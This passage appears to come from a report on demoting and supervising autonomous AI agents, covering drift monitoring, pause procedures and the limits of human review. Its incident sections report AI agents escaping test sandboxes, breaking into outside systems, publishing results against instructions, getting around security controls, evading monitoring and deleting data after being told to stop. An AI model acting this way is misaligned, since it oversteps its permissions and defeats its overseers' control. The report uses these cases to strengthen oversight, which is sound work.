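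One remedy is to compare the claimed rate with many higher rates at once. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test that gives equal weight to a range of possible failure rates and revokes permission when the combined likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20. The 5% covers the whole planned deployment, and the cases needn't be independent. The guarantee requires that the chance of failure on each task, given everything that came before, stays at or below the reference rate. A run of near-identical requests that the agent gets wrong for the same reason would break that condition. The retailer can reduce this problem by drawing its 100 audited decisions at random from the whole day.

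### Cumulative sums in hospitals and on satellite images

Feng, Phillips and colleagues simulated a system that forecasts blood pressure, with one new patient at each step. At step 30 they changed the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. A cumulative-sum chart, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, signalled five steps later, at step 35. The simulated change was large, so this result doesn't show how quickly a chart would detect a subtle one.

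Luis and colleagues applied the method retrospectively, running 898 real chest X-rays from one hospital trust through two commercial AI systems. They kept charts for each finding a system could report. Hospitals rarely learn promptly which findings were correct, so the charts compared how often the software reported a finding with how often the patients' age and sex would predict it. One chart was designed to detect a doubling of the odds and another a halving. To set the limits, the researchers simulated 5,000 runs of stable performance for each finding and chose the value that gave a false alarm in about 5% of them.

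Most findings stayed stable. The charts for the first product signalled three times, because it reported one kind of lung opacity more often than expected and two findings about the aorta less often. The charts for the second signalled once, because it reported more masses in the middle of the chest than expected. It isn't clear that any of these was a fault. The patients could have changed in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the researchers did not adjust for running many charts at once. If each product had reported 20 findings, there would have been 80 charts, and with a 5% chance of a false signal on each, about four would have signalled by chance. Such a signal should start a review rather than a demotion.

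The study also lost the equivalent data from the second trust because the platform kept raw records for only 30 days and nobody extracted them in time. A retailer that deletes its audits that quickly couldn't work out when its agent began to fail.

*Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) connects the chart directly to a demotion. For each image, its monitor sends the same AI model six overlapping requests for a description and measures how much the answers disagree. Each attribute the agent reports has its own chart, and the monitor disables an attribute the first time its chart crosses the limit. The researchers set one limit for all the charts together, so that the chance of any false alarm was 5% in simulated normal conditions. The shared limit deals with the problem of many charts, and the monitor needs no correct answers for comparison. But it would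 not detect an error that the model repeats in all six answers.

### Errors too rare to count

None of these methods protects against a catastrophic error that happens once in 100,000 decisions. The refund agent would make one about every 25 days, but an audit of 100 decisions a day would include one about every 1,000 days. If the errors became ten times as frequent, the audit would still take 100 days on average to find the first.

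An organisation that tracks only its agent's error rate can miss most of the harm the agent does, because rare catastrophic errors can outweigh all the ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary wrong refund costs $50 and a catastrophic one, in which the agent exposes customers' bank details, costs $500,000. If ordinary errors occur in 1% of decisions, they cost an average of 50 cents per decision. If catastrophic errors occur once in 100,000 decisions, they cost an average of $5 per decision, ten times as much, but add only a thousandth of a percentage point to the error rate.

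Severe failures therefore need their own triggers. The retailer can list failures that lead to demotion the first time they happen, such as disclosing bank details or refunding more than the original payment. It should look for them in all 4,000 decisions, using automatic checks and customers' complaints, because a sample will almost never contain one.

Near misses should count too. If the agent tries to refund $40,000 on a $40 order and a payment limit blocks it, neither the customer nor the retailer is harmed, but the agent's judgment was as bad as if the refund had gone through. Near misses usually outnumber disasters, so they give earlier warning. Malik's network agents produce this kind of evidence when the system automatically reverses a repair that fails its checks or blocks an action that could affect too many devices. He considers the frequency of reversals when deciding on promotions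 but doesn't list it among the grounds for demotion, where it would be at least as useful.

A count of near misses can rise for good reasons, such as staff starting to report them or someone tightening a limit, so a rising count should start a review rather than automatic demotion. But a single near miss that would have been catastrophic should have the same consequence for the agent as the catastrophe itself. Otherwise the agent keeps its autonomy only because another safeguard worked, and that safeguard may fail next time.

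### Amazon, Kiro and a disputed cause

In February 2026 Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed publicly about whether an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, which cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees also described a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. According to the newspaper, the engineers in both cases didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required.

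Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. It also said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

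Neither side disputes that someone's permissions were too broad. Amazon says that it afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and The Decoder reports that it also trained staff. Peer review means a second person checks a risky change, whether an engineer or an agent proposes it, so it would have been the right precaution on either account. Amazon didn't need to settle the cause before requiring it, and other organisations don't need to either.

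Amazon distinguished between an access problem and an "AI autonomy issue", but the two can overlap. If a misconfigured role let Kiro do more than Amazon intended, Kiro was working above its intended autonomy level, even if its software behaved exactly as designed. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but comparing how often mistakes happen doesn't show whether the rare mistakes made with AI tools are worse.

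A similar dispute followed in March over whether outages on Amazon's shopping site counted as AI failures. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference was gone before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It said that only one involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

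A trigger that reads "demote if the agent caused the outage" would invite this argument every time and give the people responsible for the agent a reason to call the event user error. The retailer should base its triggers on what happened. "Demote if a change made by the agent, or on its advice, interrupts a service that customers use" would have covered the December outage as the Financial Times described it and the March incident as Amazon described it. The retailer should define a repeat just as carefully. Kiro and Amazon Q Developer are different tools, and by Amazon's account the two events took place in different parts of the company. But if the Financial Times is right that both agents acted without a second person's approval, both events involved the same weakness.

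The best argument for waiting is that a hasty demotion may restrict the wrong thing. If the cause was a role that gave any user too much access, restricting only Kiro would still let engineers delete the same system by hand. This risk is a reason to start by restricting everything the plausible causes have in common, as the peer-review rule does, and to narrow the restriction once the cause is known.

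## Carrying out the demotion

At 10:40 on a Tuesday morning, the refund agent emails one customer's bank details to another. Disclosing bank details is on the retailer's list of failures that require demotion the first time they happen, so the staff don't have to debate whether to act. The agent decides an average of about 167 requests an hour over a 24-hour day, and it could repeat the mistake on any of them. The staff follow seven steps to demote it.

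1. Contain the harm. The engineer on duty blocks the agent's outgoing emails and holds every refund that hasn't yet gone out, without waiting to learn the cause.
2. Choose the scope. A restriction can cover one task, one operating domain, one version of the model or everything. The agent writes emails for all kinds of refund, so restricting it only for the kind that went wrong could leave the same fault active in the others.
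3. Deal with work in progress. Requests that the agent hasn't started go to reviewers. Refunds that it has approved but not paid wait for a person to check them. Half-finished work needs the most care, because if the agent has paid a customer but not yet updated the order, the next person to open the request may pay again.
4. Revoke permissions. An administrator removes the agent's access to the email and payment systems. It can still draft a decision, but only a reviewer can carry it out.
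5. Preserve logs. Someone turns off automatic deletion and copies the agent's instructions, inputs and actions, and notes which version of the model was running.
6. Tell operators and users which mode now applies. Reviewers learn that no refund goes out without their approval. Customers with open requests learn that a person will decide them and that this will take longer. (Notifying regulators and the customer whose details leaked is a separate job with its own deadlines.)
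7. Confirm that the change took effect. The engineer submits a test refund and checks that it stops in a reviewer's queue. She also tries to make a payment with the agent's old credentials and checks that the payment system refuses it.

The order of these steps can change. Containment sometimes destroys evidence, for example if an engineer wipes and rebuilds the machine the agent was running on, so whoever stops the agent should copy the logs first if that takes only a moment. Stopping immediately can also do harm. A driverless car has to get out of traffic before it stops, and an agent halfway through moving a database may do less damage by finishing.

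If the retailer installed a new version of the model on Monday, the timing doesn't prove that the new version caused the leak. The retailer could limit the scope of the demotion by going back to the old version, but it should search that version's emails for similar leaks before letting it work alone.

### Taking permissions away

Telling the agent to ask before each refund is quicker than changing its permissions, but an instruction alone may not really demote the agent, because it can still issue refunds without asking. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so an agent may stop following an instruction hours after receiving it.

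OpenAI removed access altogether after a more serious failure. In July 2026, several of its models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), the company then deactivated and encrypted the internal research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

Some permissions are easy to miss because they have nothing to do with the system's task. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut many of the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack its defences, a practice known as red-teaming. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of the remaining services, which gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes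 training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The retailer could similarly overlook a nightly script that holds a copy of the agent's payment credentials, or a session that the agent opened before the change and that keeps working until it expires.

A setting can also show the wrong state. In October 2025 a fault at OpenAI affected several features, including agents, in business and education customers' workspaces. According to a status notice copied in IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), some features disappeared and others were "unexpectedly enabled even when toggled off". IsDown recorded that the fault lasted about 21 hours. An administrator who checked only the switch could have believed a feature was off while people were still using it. The retailer's engineer therefore tests a refund and a payment instead of looking at the settings page.

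### A full pause or supervised operation

The retailer could keep the agent drafting decisions for people to approve, or pause it and have people do all the work. A pause is safer when nobody understands the failure or when people can't intervene in time. Supervised operation keeps the service running and lets people see how the agent behaves on real work.

Understanding the failure matters because reviewers are better at catching a fault when they know what to look for. The earlier figures were one disclosure of bank details in 100,000 decisions and $500,000 of harm per disclosure, which gives an expected harm of $20,000 a day. Approving every decision still costs $5,000 a day. Suppose staff working without the agent take twice as long and cost $10,000 a day.

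| Arrangement | Staff | Expected harm from disclosures | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, reviewers catch 90% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Supervised, reviewers catch 50% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Paused, people do the work | $10,000 | none from the agent | $10,000 |

Supervision is cheaper only if reviewers catch more than 75% of the disclosures. On Tuesday morning the retailer has no idea what share they would catch, so it should pause the agent. Once it knows that the agent copies details from the wrong customer's file, for example, reviewers can check for exactly that, and supervision may become the better choice. (Even then, they have to keep reading carefully, which is hard to do for long.)

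Monitoring is often the only possible way to supervise a car in traffic or an agent that takes thousands of small actions an hour. If such a system can do harm faster than anyone can react, the organisation has to pause it or restrict it to slower work.

The argument that supervision produces evidence is strongest for common faults. At a 3% error rate, reviewers see plenty of mistakes on the first day, but they could wait weeks for another disclosure of bank details. The retailer would learn more about that fault by pausing the agent and rerunning old requests in a copy of the system that can't send anything to customers.

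The retailer can also combine the two. It could pause the agent's emails and send customers a standard message instead, while reviewers approve its refund decisions. This works only if reviewers must approve everything the agent can still do.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused its long-running model completely before restoring it under closer supervision. This comes from OpenAI's own account, published on July 20, 2026, which contains few figures. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.

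Limited, monitored internal use revealed failures that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. In one case, the model was told to share results only inside the company, but it got past a restriction and published them on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work, so containing the model could only prevent further publication.

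In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security control blocked it, it found a way around the control and said openly that it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable alone, so a person approving one action at a time might have agreed to all of them, even though nobody would have approved the result. This was a good reason to pause the model, because the usual supervision wasn't designed to catch this kind of failure.

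During the pause OpenAI made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the incidents. Improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in later use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over longer runs, which kept its behaviour in line with them for longer.
- It added the monitor that reviews whole sessions.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, see what the model had done and see when the monitor had stepped in.

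OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of the actions the safeguards caught. It also cautions that the model may not repeat its behaviour in a replay, so if nothing goes wrong, that may be only because the model did something different that time.

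The label "low severity" is also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and nothing happened. The retailer would count that as a near miss and judge it by what the command could have done.

OpenAI restored limited internal access after the replay. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had set the first version of the monitor to interrupt often and was adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Those adjustments deserve as much scrutiny as the decision to restore access, because each one lets the model do a little more without a person looking.

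The company could pause the model completely partly because only its own staff used it. The company doesn't say how long the pause lasted or what the lost work cost. A retailer with 4,000 customers waiting each day would find a full pause harder, but the same sequence would suit it well: stopping the system, turning the failures into tests, building supervision that can catch them, and only then returning the system to limited use.

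### Wider pauses in training and testing

OpenAI and Anthropic paused more of their work later in the summer of 2026. These pauses applied to training and testing models rather than to deployed products, so they were not demotions. The choices about scope were still similar, because a model in training can run code and use tools, and can do harm outside the company if its restrictions fail.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in its research computing clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra,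 a forthcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Other research continued. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on that date, as were many workloads that hadn't yet moved to more secure systems.

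In September, OpenAI paused training a second time after an agent that should have had no live internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot during a training run. OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, dates this to September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, which is probably a slip. OpenAI says it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which fits September 20.

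Accounts also differ on what prompted the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, notes that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI's report attributes the pause to the September 20 incident. The company first stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced this on September 25, so the wider pause may have lasted fewer than 11 days. ChatGPT and the public service for developers kept running, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report.

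The September 20 incident also shows why somebody has to check that a stop has worked. Qianlong reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that it expected teams to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If that rule applied here, the run was stopped about two hours late. At its usual pace, the refund agent would make about 330 decisions in that time.

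Anthropic's pause was narrower. On July 30 the company had reported that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It then paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own evaluations. It also paused reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks, but only in its higher-risk training environments (the sets of tasks and tools a model practises with). According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company used the time to build software that detects a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. By August 31, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed.

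A narrow pause lets more work continue, but it is safe only if the company knows which environments are risky. Anthropic's account gives some reason to doubt that a company will know this. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and expanded its monitoring of the agents its staff used. It now says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by third parties, where the July incidents happened. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. If the retailer restricts only the tasks in which it has already seen a failure, it could also overlook risky environments.

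### Conditions for ending a pause

A pause needs a written condition for ending it. Without one, the pause will probably either last until somebody important loses patience or become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the August announcement that pacing AI development means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, adds that there is no guarantee OpenAI or Anthropic will allow themselves enough time.

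OpenAI put its largest training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it didn't set a date or say how much evidence would be enough. An outsider couldn't have judged whether a restart was justified, and OpenAI's own staff may have found it hard to agree. Anthropic was more specific about the environments it kept paused on August 31, saying that some needed a manual review and others an updated version of the detection software.

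OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap the agent used and do more red-teaming. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet. If OpenAI had required only a fix for the known gap, it could have restarted training with those weaknesses still in place.

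OpenAI didn't restore everything on October 1. It abandoned the affected training run, and it is keeping its most advanced models off the internet during training until it considers its safeguards adequate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

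On Tuesday afternoon, the retailer could set its own conditions for turning the agent's emails back on. Engineers would have to reproduce the leak, show that their fix prevents it, and find no other way for one customer's details to reach another. The head of customer operations would then have to sign off. The retailer should also set a date, perhaps Friday of the following week, for her to decide what to do if the engineers still can't explain the leak.

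## Making human supervision work after a demotion

By Thursday the engineers know how the refund agent leaked a customer's bank details, and the retailer ends the pause. The agent drafts decisions again, and a person approves each one before any money is sent. For this to make the agent safe, the supervisor needs time to look at each decision, information to judge it, the skill to recognise a bad one, the authority to refuse it, and enough attention to keep doing this late in the afternoon.

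A person can have the authority to stop an agent but lack the means to do it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. The refund reviewers are better placed, because the payment system rejects any refund they haven't approved. But if the retailer judges them by how many requests they clear, they will be reluctant to spend time refusing one.

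### Fifteen reviewers or five

The retailer's original plan allowed three minutes per request. Putting the order, the customer's message and the relevant line of the refund policy on one screen might cut that to 90 seconds. Reviewing 4,000 decisions a day would then take 100 hours. If each reviewer does seven productive hours in a shift, the retailer needs 15 reviewers at work every day, including weekends, so it has to employ more than 15.

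If only five reviewers are available, they have 35 hours a day between them, which is enough to review 1,400 decisions properly. The other 2,600 have to be handled some other way.

If the retailer let customers wait, the queue would reach 13,000 requests after five days, more than nine days' work for the five reviewers, and would still be growing.

If managers insist that reviewers clear the queue, each decision gets about 31 seconds, a third of the time it needs. Reviewers will probably read some decisions and approve the rest without reading them. This can happen without anyone deciding it should, and it is hard to notice afterwards because the records show a human approval for every refund.

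The retailer could instead rank decisions by risk, review the top 1,400 each day and let the agent handle the rest alone. This would be a partial demotion, because 2,600 decisions a day would still be unsupervised, and the retailer should say so to its managers and customers. The ranking also has to fit the kind of failure that led to the demotion. Ranking by value would send a $300 refund to a reviewer, but the agent could still leak bank details in an unreviewed email about a $5 refund.

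AI companies review a much smaller share of their agents' work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. The paper estimates that people see about 0.0001% of the agents' activity, or less. At that rate, someone at the retailer would look at one refund every 250 days. Safety then depends almost entirely on the flagging software, and people who read only flagged transcripts can't see what it missed. The retailer should therefore use some of its 1,400 reviews to check decisions picked at random from the low-risk group.

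### Automation complacency

Hiring all 15 reviewers gives them enough time, but they may still stop looking carefully. Automation complacency is the poor monitoring that develops when people rely on a system that usually works. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem it didn't flag.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. A memo telling the refund reviewers to be careful is therefore unlikely to help much.

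Reviewers can get worse at catching an agent's errors as the agent improves, because people are poorer at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails. A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each decision gets through 280 in a seven-hour day. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, about three of those decisions are errors, or one every two and a half hours.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail how the supervision failed.

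The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It did not determine that a crash was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software not to make an emergency stop if braking could no longer prevent the collision, and relied on the driver to act.

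The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the 19-minute trip looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

The operator had most of what a supervisor needs, but she wasn't paying attention. The street was lit, her view was clear, and she could take control at any time. Uber's training had included practice on a closed course with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, and the board ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. It named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

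Other findings concerned the company:

- Uber didn't adequately recognise the risk of automation complacency or develop effective measures against it.
- About five months before the crash, it went from two people in each test car to one. This gave the remaining person more to do and removed a second pair of eyes.
- It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this driver's videos.
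- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without replacing all that they could do.

Uber also had evidence that its supervision was failing. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed some recordings and found 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The reviews usually followed a report of a possible violation, so the company couldn't know how many other drivers were doing the same.

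When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. Drivers could drive for at most four hours per shift, with a break after two. The board said that the second person and the live monitoring "begin to address" the failures of oversight, but it had no measurements of their effect. The limit on hours wouldn't have prevented this crash, which happened 19 minutes into a trip.

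### How many errors people catch

The largest recent experiment comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that auto mode, an automatic check that uses another AI model to judge each action, will replace most of the approval prompts in the company's coding agent, and compares it with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

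The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. But even the early rate was low, which suggests that tiredness is only part of the problem.

People caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both human review and auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that adds inattentive human approval to a good automatic check catches very little more.

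This doesn't prove that the automatic check beats a careful person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It says switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

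Yan found a much higher catch rate in a different setting. In the study, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some were asked to approve each action. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. People with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unauthorised actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that went through, people had approved 133.

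The published counts imply that people with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unauthorised actions and people who reviewed every action blocked about 60%. Both figures are far above 13.6%. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unauthorised, whereas Anthropic's testers encountered only one planted command in a whole session of other work. The refund reviewers have no other work to distract them, but they will rarely see errors, so we can't predict from either study how well they will do.

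People also miss errors when reviewing is their whole task and no AI system is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training helped only modestly.

Some of these failures happen because the reviewer lacks information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file problems with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A refund reviewer who sees only "Send email to customer" has the same problem. Even reading the email may not be enough, because a line of bank details looks normal unless the reviewer can see whose details they are. *AI Agents Push Humans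 Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone.

However, more information doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies on how people check an agent's work. Participants who were shown a long display of the agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A retailer that judged a new review screen only by its reviewers' speed and confidence could therefore wrongly conclude that their decisions had improved.

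### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A rate this high could be a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without scrutiny. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight.

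But the approval rate alone can't show that users aren't reading the prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the refund agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its decisions and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. The retailer couldn't reliably tell the two reviewers apart using one day's approvals.

An approval rate becomes informative when compared with a separate estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If an independent audit finds that 3% of the refund agent's decisions are wrong, and the reviewers reject only 1% of its decisions, they must be missing at least two-thirds of the errors.

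Other evidence from Claude Code does suggest fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to refuse when the question seems worth considering, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, participants described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Some skipped the review when short of time. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, especially in systems that use past approvals to decide what an agent may do next.

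The approval rate also excludes actions taken without a prompt. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The retailer should check for similar shortcuts, such as a button that approves a whole page of refunds at once.

### When the skill has gone

A reviewer can pay full attention and still not know what a bad decision looks like. Reviewers learn this partly by making decisions themselves, which the retailer's staff stopped doing when the agent took over. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes the same risk for doctors who use AI to read scans. Their skills could weaken, leaving them unprepared when control returns to them. The paper doesn't measure how much skill doctors lose or how quickly.

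Ford's experience shows that rebuilding expertise can take a company years. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had hired 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, which appears to reprint Bloomberg's original report. The veterans now run mandatory meetings on quality problems, train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools.

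Accounts of the numbers and dates differ. A BBC report, which the Safety Critical Systems Club reposted, refers to more than 300 quality inspectors rehired "in recent years". Simonetta, in *AI isn’t working, so Ford is recalling 350 human engineers*, dates the recall to "recent weeks". Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, supports the figure of 350 over three years, which is probably right.

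According to Simonetta, a Ford vice-president said that experienced technicians had left before passing on what they knew to the systems meant to replace them. So neither the company's software nor its remaining staff had that knowledge. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of quality in the first three months of ownership, and its executives credit the veterans. The improvement could have other causes too, and Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America.

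A retailer that demotes its agent can't wait three years for its reviewers to develop expertise. It could keep them in practice by asking each one to decide ten requests a day without seeing the agent's draft, starting while the agent still works alone. Comparing their decisions with the agent's would also show whether the reviewers or the agent were getting worse.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

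A careless reviewer makes an agent look better than it is, because the retailer's measured error rate counts only the errors that reviewers correct. If the agent gets 3% of its 4,000 daily decisions wrong, it makes 120 errors:

| Share of errors reviewers catch | Corrections a day | Measured error rate | Wrong decisions that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 3% | 0 |
| 50% | 60 | 1.5% | 60 |
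| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 16 | 0.4% | 104 |

If a reviewer catches half of an agent's errors, the measured error rate will be half the true rate. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would then appear to meet the retailer's 1% limit for restoring its autonomy.

To correct for this, the retailer can add 40 decisions it knows are wrong to the reviewers' queues each day, making sure that none can reach a customer even if a reviewer approves it. At 90 seconds each, they take one hour of review time. If reviewers catch 20 of the 40, the estimated catch rate is 50%, and the true error rate is the measured rate divided by the catch rate: 1.5% ÷ 0.5 = 3%.

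One day's estimate is rough. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 35% to 65%, which would put the agent's true error rate between 2.3% and 4.3%. After five days at the same rate, with 100 of 200 caught, the range for the error rate narrows to about 2.6% to 3.5%. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, it will overstate the reviewers' catch rate and understate the agent's error rate.

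Planted errors are most useful for failures that are too rare to count, such as leaks of bank details. The retailer had calculated that supervising the agent was cheaper than pausing it only if reviewers caught more than 75% of such leaks. Cutting review time to 90 seconds lowers this threshold to about 63%, if the cost of a pause stays the same. The retailer can plant fake leaks to find out within days whether reviewers catch enough of them.

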